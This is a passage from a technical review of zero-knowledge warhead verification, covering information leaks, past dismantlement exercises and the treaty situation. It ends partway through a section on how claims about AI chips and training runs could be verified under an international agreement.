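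Counting unknowns does not prove that no information leaks, because the possible values of an unknown can still be limited. In an example from Engel and Danagoulian, a hollow pit and a 6 cm filter together put 6.86 cm of plutonium in the beam. A solid ball with the same mass as the pit would be about 7.6 cm across, so an inspector who knew the mass could tell that the pit was hollow. A 6.8 cm filter prevents this inference but makes the measurement take about 10% longer.

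Changing the filter for each reading doesn't hide the pit's thickness if the inspector can measure the same angle repeatedly. Suppose the host picks each filter at random between 0 and 6 cm, and the inspector knows this. The filters average 3 cm, so the inspector could subtract 3 cm from the average total over 100 readings and learn the pit's thickness with an error of about 0.17 cm. The two sides would therefore have to limit repeated measurements as well as the number of angles.

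Hecla and Danagoulian give a formula for how much uncertainty about the isotopes an extra piece of plutonium creates. If the pit and its mask are x thick and the extra piece is y thick, the range of possible grades has the width

Δr = (y/x) (r_max − r_min)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest grades that the extra piece could have. With x = 5 cm, y = 2 cm and grades from 41% to 98%, the width is about 23 percentage points, which agrees with their simulated range of 70 to 93%. Widening it to 40 points would take an extra piece 3.5 cm thick.

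### Several spectral lines

In the made-up example from the photon method, the 300 counts from one spectral line fitted many combinations of object and foil. Measuring a second line that the material absorbs twice as strongly can distinguish between those combinations.

| Object, D | Foil, X | First line | Second line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 3.6 mm | 300 | 510 |
| 5 mm | 6.8 mm | 300 | 274 |
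| 10 mm | 16.9 mm | 300 | 131 |

If the second line gives 274 counts, the object is 5 mm thick. Real spectra are noisier and involve more unknowns, so Collins's simulated attack gave only rough estimates.

As a remedy, Vavrek and colleagues suggest adding plates of secret thickness, so that the inspector could learn only the combined thickness of object and plates from the two lines. The same plates have to stay in place while the two sides compare the reference item with the inspected item. But the host should change them before turning the objects to a new angle. Otherwise the inspector could subtract one total from the other and learn how the object's thickness differs between the two angles.

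Plates also slow the inspection. In this example, 15 mm of extra material would reduce the first line to 22% of its strength, so collecting the same number of counts would take four and a half times as long.

Another option is to record less. Vavrek and colleagues mention electronics, then under development, that would keep only one line per isotope and discard the smooth background between the lines. That background contains so many photons that even a slight dependence on the warhead might be measurable. The team found little sign of such a dependence but calls for a thorough analysis. Kowitt and colleagues likewise count neutrons in only two time intervals, because a full spectrum contains so much data that it is hard to prove none of it is sensitive.

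The mere presence of a line can also reveal that the object contains a certain element. Engel and Danagoulian suggest that the host add samples of every element with resonances in the agreed range to the filter. The inspector then cannot tell whether a line comes from the filter or the object. They also suggest a rotating shutter that lets through only neutrons of the agreed energies.

### Noise that adds up

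The preload protocol produces no spectrum to analyse, and its totals are the same on average for every design. But the host calculates the preloads from a radiograph of a genuine item, and that radiograph has its own noise.

Suppose a detector should reach a total of 1,000 bubbles, of which the item contributes 600 on average. By chance, the host's radiograph shows 624, so the host prepares a preload of 376 instead of 400, and the totals average 976. A single inspection would not reveal this error of 24, because chance shifts the total by about 32. But if the host bases the preloads for 25 inspections on the same radiograph, chance shifts the average total by only about 6, and the error becomes visible.

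The error is random, but its typical size depends on the item. It is about 17 bubbles where the item contributes 300 and about 30 where it contributes 900. An inspector could compare the errors of 50 detectors in one area with those of 50 in another to tell which part of the item blocks more neutrons.

If the host shuffles the detectors before handing them over, the inspector can no longer compare areas. However, the variance of the totals is still 1,600 instead of the expected 1,000, and the extra 600 is the item's average contribution. With 484 detectors, the number in the first Princeton design, the inspector could estimate that contribution to within about 100 from one inspection.

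The Princeton group proposes that the host reduce the noise by averaging many radiographs. Averaging 100 would lower the typical error from 24 bubbles to 2.4 and the extra variance from 600 to 6. The host must take many more radiographs than there are inspections that rely on them, or the error will eventually show up in the inspector's averages.

A longer exposure can cause a similar problem for Hecla and Danagoulian's neutron images. Scattered neutrons make the image of a pit and its mask slightly uneven, and the unevenness might depend on the pit's shape. In a simulation with 100,000 neutrons, the image still looked like that of a flat plate, but MIT's reactor could supply about a billion useful neutrons per second. A one-second exposure would reveal differences 100 times smaller, so the host would have to enforce a limit on the exposure.

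### Measuring the leak in bits

*Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (Macdonald and Kemp, 2018) proposes a way to compare leaks across protocols. If an inspector gives the true design a probability of 1/8 before a measurement and 1/2 afterwards, the inspector has learned log₂(4) = 2 bits. A more common measure is the reduction in the inspector's uncertainty, but it would also count an inspector who becomes certain of a wrong answer as having learned something. In the paper's measure, misleading data counts as negative learning.

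On average, the inspector learns

I(Θ; X) + D(p_true(X) ‖ p₀(X))

where Θ is the design and X the data. The first term, the mutual information, measures how strongly the data depends on the design. The second measures how far the inspector's predictions of the data, p₀, differ from the true probabilities, so it is larger for an inspector who starts out with wrong beliefs.

The host can calculate the first term without knowing what the inspector believes. Since the second term is never negative, the first is a lower bound on the average leak. A cautious host would most want an upper bound, but Macdonald and Kemp show that no general one exists.

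With an ideal preload, both terms are zero because the totals have the same known distribution for every design. The spectrum from an encrypting foil depends partly on the design, so the first term is above zero for the foil. Calculating that term also requires specifying the probability that the host chooses each foil.

An average can hide a rare but serious leak. In the original marbles game, 99% of the totals reveal nothing, but the rest can narrow down the number in the bag. The host may also care more about some properties than others, so Macdonald and Kemp suggest giving each property a weight. The host would probably keep these weights secret because they show what it considers sensitive.

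### When the match fails

A preload hides the reference item only if the inspected item matches it. If a fake brings a detector's total to 1,100 instead of 1,000, the inspector learns that the fake adds 100 more bubbles than the reference item would. If the inspector then gets access to the fake and finds that it adds 700, the reference item must add 600. If the host had presented an empty container, it would have added 1,000 bubbles for a total of 1,400, and the inspector could have immediately subtracted to find the preload of 400.

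An honest host can reveal the same information by mistake. In this invented example, the host has put a genuine object one detector's width too far to the right.

| Detector | Correct count | Preload | Count from the shifted object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 500 | 500 | 800 | 1,300 |
| 4 | 600 | 400 | 500 | 900 |

Suppose the inspector guesses what went wrong and knows that detector 1 is beyond the edge of the object. The shifted object then adds 1,000 at detector 2, so the preload there was 200 and the correct count is 800. The shifted object adds those 800 at detector 3, so the preload there was 500. The inspector can repeat this step across the whole object, although noise makes each result less accurate than the last. Shuffling the detectors prevents this, because the inspector has to know which ones are neighbours.

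A false alarm caused by chance is harmless to the host, because random fluctuations in the count don't depend on any fault in the object. Real differences between genuine items are more of a concern. For their neutron method, Engel and Danagoulian calculate that pits should still match if their ages differ by less than ten years or their sizes by less than 1 mm. They leave a more exact answer to people with access to classified information about how pits are made.

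The risk of a leak may deter a host from cheating, but not if the host cares little about the secret, for example because the design is obsolete. Honest hosts also face this risk, because they can make handling errors. If they make an error in one comparison out of 1,000 on average, there is an 86% chance of at least one error in 2,000 comparisons. A state that considers its designs vital might therefore refuse to take part, even if it does not intend to cheat.

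A commitment before disclosure is meant to solve this problem. With bubble detectors, the bubbles could serve as the commitment. The host would first count them where the inspector could not see, using equipment that cannot alter them, and then either show them to the inspector or declare the round void. In a void round, both sides would watch the host erase the bubbles by pressurizing the detectors. The inspector would learn only that the host did not want to show the result.

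A cheating host could void every round that exposes the fake, so the two sides would have to limit the number of void rounds. If a fake passes each round with probability 1/2, it passes ten in a row about 0.1% of the time. If the host may void one of the ten, the fake escapes detection 11 times in 1,024, or about 1.1% of the time. Allowing one void round would let an honest host make one mistake without revealing anything about the design, and three or four extra rounds would bring the fake's chance of passing back down to about 0.1%.

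## Inspection exercises: what happens between the measurement and the treaty

Comparing two objects does little to verify a treaty unless the inspector knows where they came from and the host allows the equipment near them. Scientists and governments have rehearsed these parts of an inspection since 1989, sometimes with real warheads. Most rehearsals used ordinary radiation detectors or information barriers, and many took place before anyone proposed a zero-knowledge method.

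| Year | Participants | Object | What they tried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | American and Soviet scientists | Warhead on a Soviet ship | Open radiation measurements |
| 2001 | Britain and the US | Warheads and components | Several measurement techniques |
| 2009 | Britain and Norway | Mock bomb with a cobalt source | Information barrier and chain of custody |
| 2011 | Britain and the US | Mock-up with real fissile material | Monitored dismantlement |
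| 2014 | Sandia and Los Alamos | None | Discussion of the preload protocol |
| 2025 | Sandia | Two weapon assemblies without explosives | Zero-knowledge comparison without preloads |

### Measurements on real warheads

On 5 July 1989, American and Soviet scientists measured radiation from a nuclear warhead aboard the *Slava*, a Soviet cruiser anchored off Yalta. They wanted to know whether inspectors could verify limits on ship-based nuclear cruise missiles. The Soviet side said the ship had only one nuclear weapon and told the visitors which launcher it was in. A portable germanium detector on the launch tube picked up gamma rays from uranium-235 and plutonium-239, and could probably have identified both from 4 metres away. Cochran (1989), who led the delegation from the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group, wrote that the US government had opposed the experiment.

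The warhead was easy to detect because the launcher was above deck and had no shielding. Nothing protected the host's information, since the Americans saw the whole spectrum. A spectrum does not directly show a weapon's design, but Kemp and colleagues later used these measurements to model a Soviet warhead.

In the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency looked for ways to let the agency inspect material from weapons without learning classified details. Developers demonstrated detectors with information barriers to all three parties in June 1999, and to an American and Russian audience in August 2000, according to MacArthur (2000). An enclosure that never opens protects the host's data but is hard to authenticate, so the barrier needed an open mode for inspecting the interior, with a circuit to ensure that no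 classified information was present when the doors were open. The agency never put such a system into regular use.

Britain and the United States could go further with real weapons because a 1958 agreement allows them to share classified nuclear information. The US agency that maintains the nuclear stockpile describes 15 years of their joint work (NNSA, 2017). In April 2001, they tried several kinds of detector on warheads and components at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. In this and later campaigns, they found techniques that could confirm some properties of an object in a sealed container, but none that could confirm every property a treaty might list. The visitors were allowed to know the classified information, so a leak to them would have done no harm, and they had less reason than a rival's inspectors to search the data for it.

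### Following a bomb through dismantlement

Even after confirming that a container holds a warhead, an inspector must make sure that the host doesn't divert the plutonium while taking the warhead apart. Britain and Norway rehearsed this in June 2009 and described the exercise in *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative* (2010). The exercise was part of the first such collaboration between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. To avoid passing on weapon secrets, they swapped roles. Norway played Torland, a nuclear state dismantling an "Odin" bomb, and Britain played inspectors from non-nuclear Luvania. A cobalt-60 source stood in for the plutonium core.

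1. The inspectors swept the dismantlement area for hidden radioactive material and placed seals inside it.
2. They used an information barrier to check the container that supposedly held the bomb. A green light meant that it had detected the declared material.
3. After each stage of dismantlement, they used the barrier on the core's container and ordinary detectors on all the others. Only containers with no radioactive material could leave.
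4. They sealed the core's container each time and followed it to a monitored store.
5. They swept the area again to check that nothing had been left behind.

The host supplied the seals, so the inspectors added glitter in glue to each one and photographed its random pattern. They later switched back and forth between old and new photographs to spot any change.

Some seals started to peel off the painted walls. Vehicles were almost impossible to seal, and the inspectors could not rule out that covered tools concealed a source or a shielded container. Inspectors sometimes outnumbered host staff, so some inspectors had a chance to take measurements unsupervised. All the equipment in the secure area came from the host, and nobody authenticated it.

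Both teams still reported high confidence that they had met their obligations. Their confidence is weak evidence that the procedures would work against a state determined to cheat, because both teams wanted the exercise to work and became friendlier during the week. The teams also identified several moments when the host could have diverted material. Norway and the United Kingdom point out that the host could not have predicted these opportunities and might not have risked using them, but a real host could spend years looking for better ones.

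The UK-Norway Initiative (2012) reports another exercise in Britain in December 2010. Larger groups have since rehearsed similar procedures. Norway, Sweden, Britain and the United States held an exercise called LETTERPRESS at a British air base in 2017, and France and Germany ran a multinational exercise called NuDiVe in Jülich, Germany, in 2019 and 2022.

Britain and the United States held their own exercises in working weapons facilities. At Burghfield in England in 2002, minor disagreements escalated into mistrust before the teams began to compromise. In 2006, staff at Pantex, a Texas plant that assembles and dismantles warheads, gave scripted answers, and the visitors at first wondered whether the staff were real employees. In a 2008 exercise, a physicist from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory performed the information barrier's function by hand.

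In November 2011, the United States and the United Kingdom dismantled a realistic mock-up with real fissile material and simulated explosives. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes how the teams first negotiated the rules as two invented countries, Tachonia and Avalonia. The teams surrounded the work with cameras, seals, tamper-indicating panels and radiation detectors, which they called a "room within a room". A zero-knowledge measurement can't replace this monitoring, because two matching results a week apart don't show what happened to the object in between.

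### Finding a genuine reference item

The inspectors in Norway could not confirm that the object was an Odin bomb. The barrier detected the expected material, and the host's documents made its claim more plausible, but a fake could have contained the same material and come with the same documents. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the initialisation problem and left it unsolved.

A zero-knowledge comparison has the same problem with its reference item. On 3 September 2014, specialists in radiation detection, cryptography and arms control from Sandia and Los Alamos met to examine the preload protocol of Glaser and colleagues. They had no objects to measure, so they worked through the published procedure step by step. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) point out in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* that all the items a host presents could match each other and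 still be empty containers. They saw no alternative to having a trusted warhead available at each inspection.

Glaser and colleagues had suggested taking this warhead from a deployed missile because they assumed a state would not deploy fakes. But a host that expects the inspection could install a fake beforehand. The panel therefore proposed that the inspector choose several missiles from a large number and check that their warheads match.

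Suppose a state has put identical dummies on half of its missiles. If the inspector chooses five warheads at random, all of them are dummies with probability 1/32, and all are genuine with the same probability. Otherwise, with probability 15/16, the selection contains both kinds and the comparison should fail. A state could still pass by putting dummies on every missile and hiding the real warheads. It would then have to go without much of its deployed force, but it might accept this for a few days if it knew when the inspectors were coming. The inspectors would therefore have to choose the missiles at short notice and prevent any swap from that moment on.

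The chain of custody has to start at the missile and continue for as long as the treaty uses the reference item. If the host had unobserved access to the item even once, it could swap in a dummy, and later matches would prove nothing. Keeping an item secure for years is much harder than keeping a room secure for a week. Norway and the United Kingdom warn that, over a long period, a host with a state's resources could exploit any weakness in the seals.

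The panel asked whether a protocol could compare an item with the reference as it was years earlier, so that the reference would not have to be present, but left this as an open problem. Marleau (2025) suggests that confidence can instead pass along a chain of pairwise comparisons. If A matches the trusted warhead and B matches A, then B should be genuine too. Inspectors could also compare two items first and authenticate one later. This makes the reference item's schedule more flexible, but inspectors then have to keep track of every item that links one comparison to the next. Small differences that each comparison tolerates could also add up along a long chain.

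### Where the cryptographic model stops fitting

The panel thought the most valuable part of the protocol was the inspector's last-minute choice of which preload to use with which object. This idea works with any detector sensitive to the relevant differences, and it gives the inspector some control even if the host owns the equipment.

Repeating the test is harder than in cryptography, where a computer can run thousands of rounds. The panel estimated that one measurement could take from tens of minutes to hours, and doubted that anyone would make many more than tens of measurements per object. If a cheat passes each round half the time, it takes seven rounds to bring the chance of passing them all below 1%. With two objects per round and an hour for each exposure, seven rounds take 14 hours of beam time. Assigning many preloads at once is more efficient. The panel left open how much this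 would help, but Philippe and colleagues later derived a bound for n objects that gives an answer.

A recurring error in the beam can also leak information. Suppose every detector should reach 1,000 counts, but the neutron generator always delivers 5% too few neutrons. A detector with a preload of 400 then averages 970, and one with a preload of 100 averages 955. Random variation hides this difference in a single inspection, but averaging over 100 inspections reveals it. The panel suggested using a separate detector to monitor the beam.

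The host and inspector also have more complicated motives than Alice and Bob. A host might deliberately fail a test now and then, as a threat or to keep others guessing about its arsenal. A zero-knowledge proof also normally convinces only the verifier, since anyone could have staged the record. This is a disadvantage under a treaty, because other governments may want evidence that the host and inspector did not collude. They might have to send observers or carry out their own inspections.

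### Who supplies the equipment and who holds it last

In the 2009 exercise, the host supplied the equipment for safety and security reasons. The Princeton group explains why host-supplied electronics are a problem in a paper in *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014), the proceedings of a workshop co-sponsored by the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management. A host could add a hardware Trojan, a hidden change to a circuit, during design, manufacture, assembly or shipping. If the inspector chooses one circuit out of ten and takes the others apart, the inspector is likely to discover a swap made during shipping. But a Trojan made by altering the impurities in the silicon may be undetectable, and it might act only at a certain temperature or after the circuit has aged.

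The inspector usually cannot examine an information barrier after it has measured a warhead, because the barrier might still contain secret data. Preloaded bubble detectors avoid this problem because the inspector can test them after a successful comparison, though not before.

Inspectors might also want to see the equipment reject a known fake, to be sure that it is measuring something. Marleau and colleagues considered letting the inspector bring one. But with preloads, a failed match reveals part of the secret, so the host would first need a way to show the failure without revealing that information.

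Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories looked for equipment that the inspector could examine at any time (*Investigation into Practical Implementations of a Zero Knowledge Protocol*, 2017). They preferred CONFIDANTE, the neutron version of the device with a rotating mask, which never contains a preload. *Practical Implementation of a Zero Knowledge Protocol for Warhead Verification* (Marleau, Krentz-Wee and Schuster, 2017) warns that misaligned objects could still reveal sensitive information. Marleau later found that even with matching objects, the count fluctuates slightly as the edges of the mask pass in front of the detector. Over many measurements, these fluctuations might reveal something about the objects' design.

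In the inspection procedure that Marleau describes, the inspectors do not see the counts from the declared items, but they can first test that the detector works. They choose a distance and a mask position for a trusted neutron source kept under joint custody. The host puts the source there, and the inspectors check the count against the value they expect. The host brings in the two declared items only after this check.

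In August 2025, Marleau's team took CONFIDANTE and its gamma-ray counterpart, COGNIZANT, to Pantex. They measured two "nuclear explosive-like assemblies", which consist of a weapon's physics package without high explosives or electrical components. Both devices could distinguish matching from different items. For the matching case, the team had planned to measure one object twice if no identical pair was available. They probably did this, since the two assemblies were also used as the different items. If so, the matching case did not include the small variations between two genuine weapons.

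### A barrier that the inspector gives away

Philippe and colleagues address the custody problem with a single-use information barrier, which they describe for the attribute approach. The inspector supplies the device, and the host keeps it and may take it apart before revealing the results. The host may also calibrate it before the inspection and repeat the measurements afterwards.

The host can operate the device inside a glove box that blocks radio signals. The host supplies only simple parts, such as detector crystals, which the inspector can check afterwards. The inspector cannot use any memory hidden in the device, because the device never leaves.

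| | Single-use barrier | Preloaded detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepares it | Inspector | Host |
| Where the secret is | In the device during measurement, and perhaps afterwards | In the preload until the exposure is complete |
| Who can examine it afterwards | Host | Both sides, if the items match |
| What the host relies on | No signals escape, and the results contain no hidden message | Correct alignment and exposure |
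| What the inspector relies on | The host does not interfere during measurement | Random assignment, and no tampering after it |
| What defines a warhead | Agreed attributes | A reference item |

The single-use barrier makes authentication easier because the inspector built the device and knows what is in it. Certification becomes harder because the host now has to look for Trojans. The host has a better chance of finding them than an inspector would, since it has unlimited time and can destroy the device, but it may still miss one that leaks information through the results. An unexplained failure would be a warning, but even from a series of passes the inspector could learn that no item exceeded a certain mass.

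A dishonest host could exploit the delay before the results come out. If a fake fails the test, the host could accuse the inspector of supplying a rigged device, refuse to reveal the results and destroy the device. The two sides would have to limit such refusals, as they would have to limit void rounds with bubble detectors.

Checking attributes avoids the need to find and guard a reference item, but it makes a fake easier to build. A single-use barrier could compare items with a reference instead, but the initialisation problem would then return. Preloaded detectors seem better if the two sides can obtain a trusted warhead and keep it secure. Otherwise, the single-use barrier seems better, provided the host will let a rival's electronics record its secrets.

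### Beams near weapons

The Princeton and MIT methods require an active beam, and weapons facilities may not allow one. According to NNSA, British and American experts regard active neutron methods as powerful, particularly for shielded material. But the radiation requires shielding and areas that staff cannot enter, which are hard to provide where dose limits are strict. Both countries have approved only limited use of these methods in weapons facilities. Their safety procedures are also "exceptionally rigorous and not amenable to change".

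After the experiment with metal cubes, Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton demonstrate a novel physical technique* listed the safe use of beams on real warheads among the unresolved questions. Sandia's devices avoid this question by counting only the radiation that the objects emit on their own. This signal is weaker, especially for fast neutrons, so Marleau's team chose a larger detector for CONFIDANTE and accepted less sharp images.

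### The treaty position in December 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It limited deployed warheads and the missiles and bombers that carry them, but did not require inspectors to confirm that an object was a genuine warhead. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, point out that arms control treaties have historically left nonstrategic warheads outside formal verification.

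No treaty has yet used a zero-knowledge protocol to authenticate a warhead. NNSA concluded from its work with Britain that monitoring warheads and their dismantlement is technically feasible, but that many difficult questions of classification, access and law remain. Even though the two countries are allies, Pantex could not have given its visitors the access they had in 2006 without sharing classified information.

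## Design studies: could claims about AI hardware be checked the same way?

Governments that agreed to limit AI development would face some of the same problems as weapons inspectors. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running together in data centres for weeks or months. Other countries would want to know what the chips are doing, and the owner would want to keep its methods secret. The essay *If you can't trust then verify* compares AI with nuclear weapons because both depend on a scarce resource that inspectors could track, chips for AI and fissile material for weapons.

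Two reports from 2023 explored the comparison. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, expected inspectors in both fields to have to protect sensitive information, contend with well-resourced adversaries and check national inventories of items that also have peaceful uses. Baker's report found no known major failures in the strongest inspection systems for nuclear treaties, but expected states to be less willing to accept costly inspections for AI while they gave its risks a low priority. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system for detecting large training runs that break agreed rules. (Chinchilla is an AI model from 2022.)

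An AI model consists mainly of numbers called weights. Training calculates the weights, and inference uses the finished model to answer requests. Either kind of calculation is called a workload. If a treaty required states to declare every training run above a certain size, the verifier would have to check claims about the hardware as well as the workload.

| Claim | Secret | Reference | Measurement | Ways to cheat |
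|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many chips are present | Total capacity, other equipment on the site | Register of serial numbers | Count of a site's chips, tests on a sample | Dummies, a hidden second site |
| A chip matches an approved design | Circuit layout, cryptographic keys | Approved layout | Microscope scans of sampled chips | A change too small to see, a flaw in the approved design |
| Where a chip is | Exact position | Servers in known places | Delay before the chip replies | Copying the chip's key to another device |
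| How chips are connected | How the owner builds its clusters | Agreed wiring plan or speed limit | Cables, traffic, response times | Rewiring after the visit, hidden links |
| A declared workload is what ran | Weights, training data, code, customers' requests | The prover's record of the calculation | Traces saved during the work, repeats of random parts | A false record, undeclared work |

### Counting the chips

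*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspections as possible now but too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests having inspectors count chips and look for signs of tampering, in an arrangement like the one for the START nuclear treaty.

Inspectors could not examine every chip in a large data centre closely, so they would take a random sample. If a fraction p of the chips are dummies, examining n chips finds at least one dummy with probability

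1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the prover has swapped 1% of its chips for dummies and is using the real ones somewhere else. Inspecting 300 chips at random finds at least one dummy with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The total number of chips hardly matters as long as it is much larger than 300. But if only 0.1% are dummies, it takes about 3,000 inspections to reach 95%.

In a data centre with 100,000 chips, one per cent is 1,000 chips. By Shavit's figures, 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips working at full capacity could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about 115 days. That run would use almost four times as much computation as Google used to train its PaLM model in 2022.

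The 95% probability also depends on inspectors recognising every dummy they examine. If they recognise only half, the probability falls to 78%, and they would need about 600 inspections to bring it back to 95%. They might also reject genuine chips. If they wrongly reject one genuine chip in 1,000, an honest prover has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm in 300 inspections.

A larger sample doesn't help if the inspectors can't recognise dummies. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server company Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the defendants allegedly deceived inspectors with non-working replica servers that had the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, so an inspector who only read labels would have passed them all.

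Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether the equipment works. They also suggest asking owners at short notice to send back particular chips. Shavit had proposed something similar for owners who don't want inspectors in their data centres. The owner would remove sensitive parts, such as storage, and send the selected chips to a neutral site.

Counting chips at declared sites cannot rule out a secret site. Shavit therefore proposes tracking chips from the few factories that can make them, so that the verifier knows how many each owner should have. But many chips were sold before any tracking began. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre processors in 2023.

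### Comparing a chip with an approved design

Of the five tasks, checking a chip's design is the most like comparing warheads, because both involve testing whether a physical object matches a reference. Baker and colleagues describe a method that chip companies already use to investigate faults and patent disputes. Technicians strip a chip layer by layer and scan each layer with an electron microscope. They then check that the scans match the claimed layout, and that this layout contains only the claimed circuit.

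Taking a chip apart destroys it, but chips are replaceable, so the verifier can do this to a random sample, as in cut-and-choose. This wouldn't work for warheads, because no state would let an inspector take one apart.

The scan could be slow because a modern chip may have up to 100 layers. To save time, Baker and colleagues suggest stripping many copies at once, each to a different layer. That works well if every chip has the same hidden change, but poorly if the prover has altered only a few. If 1% of chips have a change in one of their 100 layers, technicians who scan one random layer per chip would need about 30,000 chips to have a 95% chance of finding a change, compared with about 300 if they scanned every layer. At $30,000 per chip, the larger sample would destroy $900 million worth of hardware.

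Whoever scans a chip also sees its design. A masked comparison, like the ones for warheads, might avoid this, but it would need far finer resolution. Princeton's neutron detectors resolve details of a few millimetres, while chip features measure nanometres. Even an electron microscope could miss some changes, such as a Trojan made by altering the impurities in the silicon.

A match also does not show whether the approved reference design is safe. If that design contains a secret back door, so does every chip that matches it. To find one, the verifier would have to analyse the design itself, which is harder than comparing two layouts.

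There are easier ways to recognise an individual chip. *5G CATS* (2026) cites work by Tee and Happel that derives a fingerprint from small manufacturing variations. Like the glitter on the seals in the British–Norwegian exercise, a fingerprint can show that a chip is the same one as before, but not that it matched the approved design in the first place.

### Where a chip is

To check a chip's location, a server in a known place sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that takes time t must come from within a distance of

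d = ct/2

where c is the speed of light. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Signals in glass fibre travel about a third slower, so the practical limit is nearer 1,000 km. The prover can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer.

This makes the method harder to fool than one that relies on the owner to report the chip's position, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out. However, the delay shows the location of the key rather than the chip, so a prover who extracts the key can leave a small device near the server to answer in the chip's place. The check also reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, because they are not connected to a network.

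Of the five claims, companies have gone furthest beyond designs on paper with location. Nvidia offers a tool called Fleet Intelligence that verifies the identity and location of its products for audits by the US Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require specialist AI cloud providers outside the US to use the tool, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026).

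A proposed US law, the Chip Security Act, would require location checks on advanced chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

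Under these rules, the US government relies on an American manufacturer to check its customers. A treaty between rivals would be harder to verify this way, because China would have little reason to trust Nvidia's keys and software, and the US would have little reason to trust a Chinese manufacturer's.

### How the chips are connected

Training a large model requires fast connections between chips, so a treaty might allow a state many chips as long as they stay in small groups. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests limiting how fast chips can exchange data. Shavit considered exempting chips with restricted connections from monitoring, but left open how a verifier could later confirm the way a data centre had connected them.

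An inspector can compare the cables with an agreed plan. But a technician could rearrange them after the visit and put them back before the next one, so the verifier needs continuous monitoring.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes dividing an inference data centre into pods of a few hundred chips. All communication in or out of a pod would pass through a monitored link. Radio waves, sound and power lines can also carry data, so the design would include sensors to detect hidden signals, and filters and jammers to weaken them. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to keep hidden channels below kilobits per second than to eliminate them.

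At one kilobit per second, copying a terabyte of weights would take more than 250 years. This rate is also far too slow for training a model across several pods. But the channel could carry about 10 million characters of text a day, so a prover could still smuggle out a model's answers.

The verifier could also measure how fast a server retrieves data. A server takes about 100 nanoseconds to read from its own memory and one or two microseconds to fetch data from another server. If the verifier asks for unpredictable pieces of data, a slow reply suggests that they are stored elsewhere. Cankaya knows of no experiment that has used this method to tell one server's memory from another's.

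### What the chips computed

A chip looks the same after a prohibited calculation as after a permitted one. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts this with nuclear inspections, which can measure uranium enrichment at a facility. To verify a workload, the two sides need a record made while the chips were working.

Most designs use hashes for this. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. Once the verifier has the hash, the prover cannot substitute another file, so the hash is a commitment, like a sealed envelope. However, a verifier who can guess the file can confirm the guess by hashing it and comparing the two hashes. To prevent this, the prover can add a secret random number to the file before hashing it.

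In Shavit's design, the chips make the hashes.

1. At random moments, a chip's built-in software pauses the work and saves a hash of the weights in its memory.
2. The prover keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, settings and intermediate weights.
3. The verifier inspects a random sample of chips, reads the hashes and looks for tampering.
4. For every hash, the prover must produce a transcript that leads to those weights.
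5. The two sides check the transcript without showing it to the verifier directly, then check whether the run followed the rules.

The moments have to be random because the prover could otherwise load harmless weights just before each one.

Suppose a prover with 100,000 H100 chips secretly uses 314 of them for a year to take a training run 10²⁵ operations past the permitted limit. Each chip saves a hash about once every ten days, so a chip used in the run has a 95% chance (1 − e⁻³) of having saved one in the past 30 days. Inspecting one chip at random therefore finds evidence of the run with probability 0.00314 × 0.95, or about 0.3%. According to Shavit's table, 771 such inspections over the year give a 90% chance of catching the run.

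Shavit also estimated the effort for a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast. Catching a run of this size would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors; the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. The number of inspections would rise in proportion to the world's stock of chips, but fall if the treaty covered only larger runs.

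Checking the transcripts is harder. Repeating a whole training run would take as much computation as the original, so the verifier would repeat only randomly chosen parts, a method called proof-of-learning. Baker and colleagues warn that a prover who has not done the training might be able to fake results that pass this test, and that exposing such fakes requires further tests.

The chips must also save the hashes correctly. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough, citing Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD security features. Chips that run other work, such as climate models, are also a problem because their software cannot easily distinguish that work from AI training. Shavit would therefore exempt some chips, so the guarantee would cover only those that the prover lets the verifier monitor.

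Cankaya's design doesn't rely on the AI chips at all.

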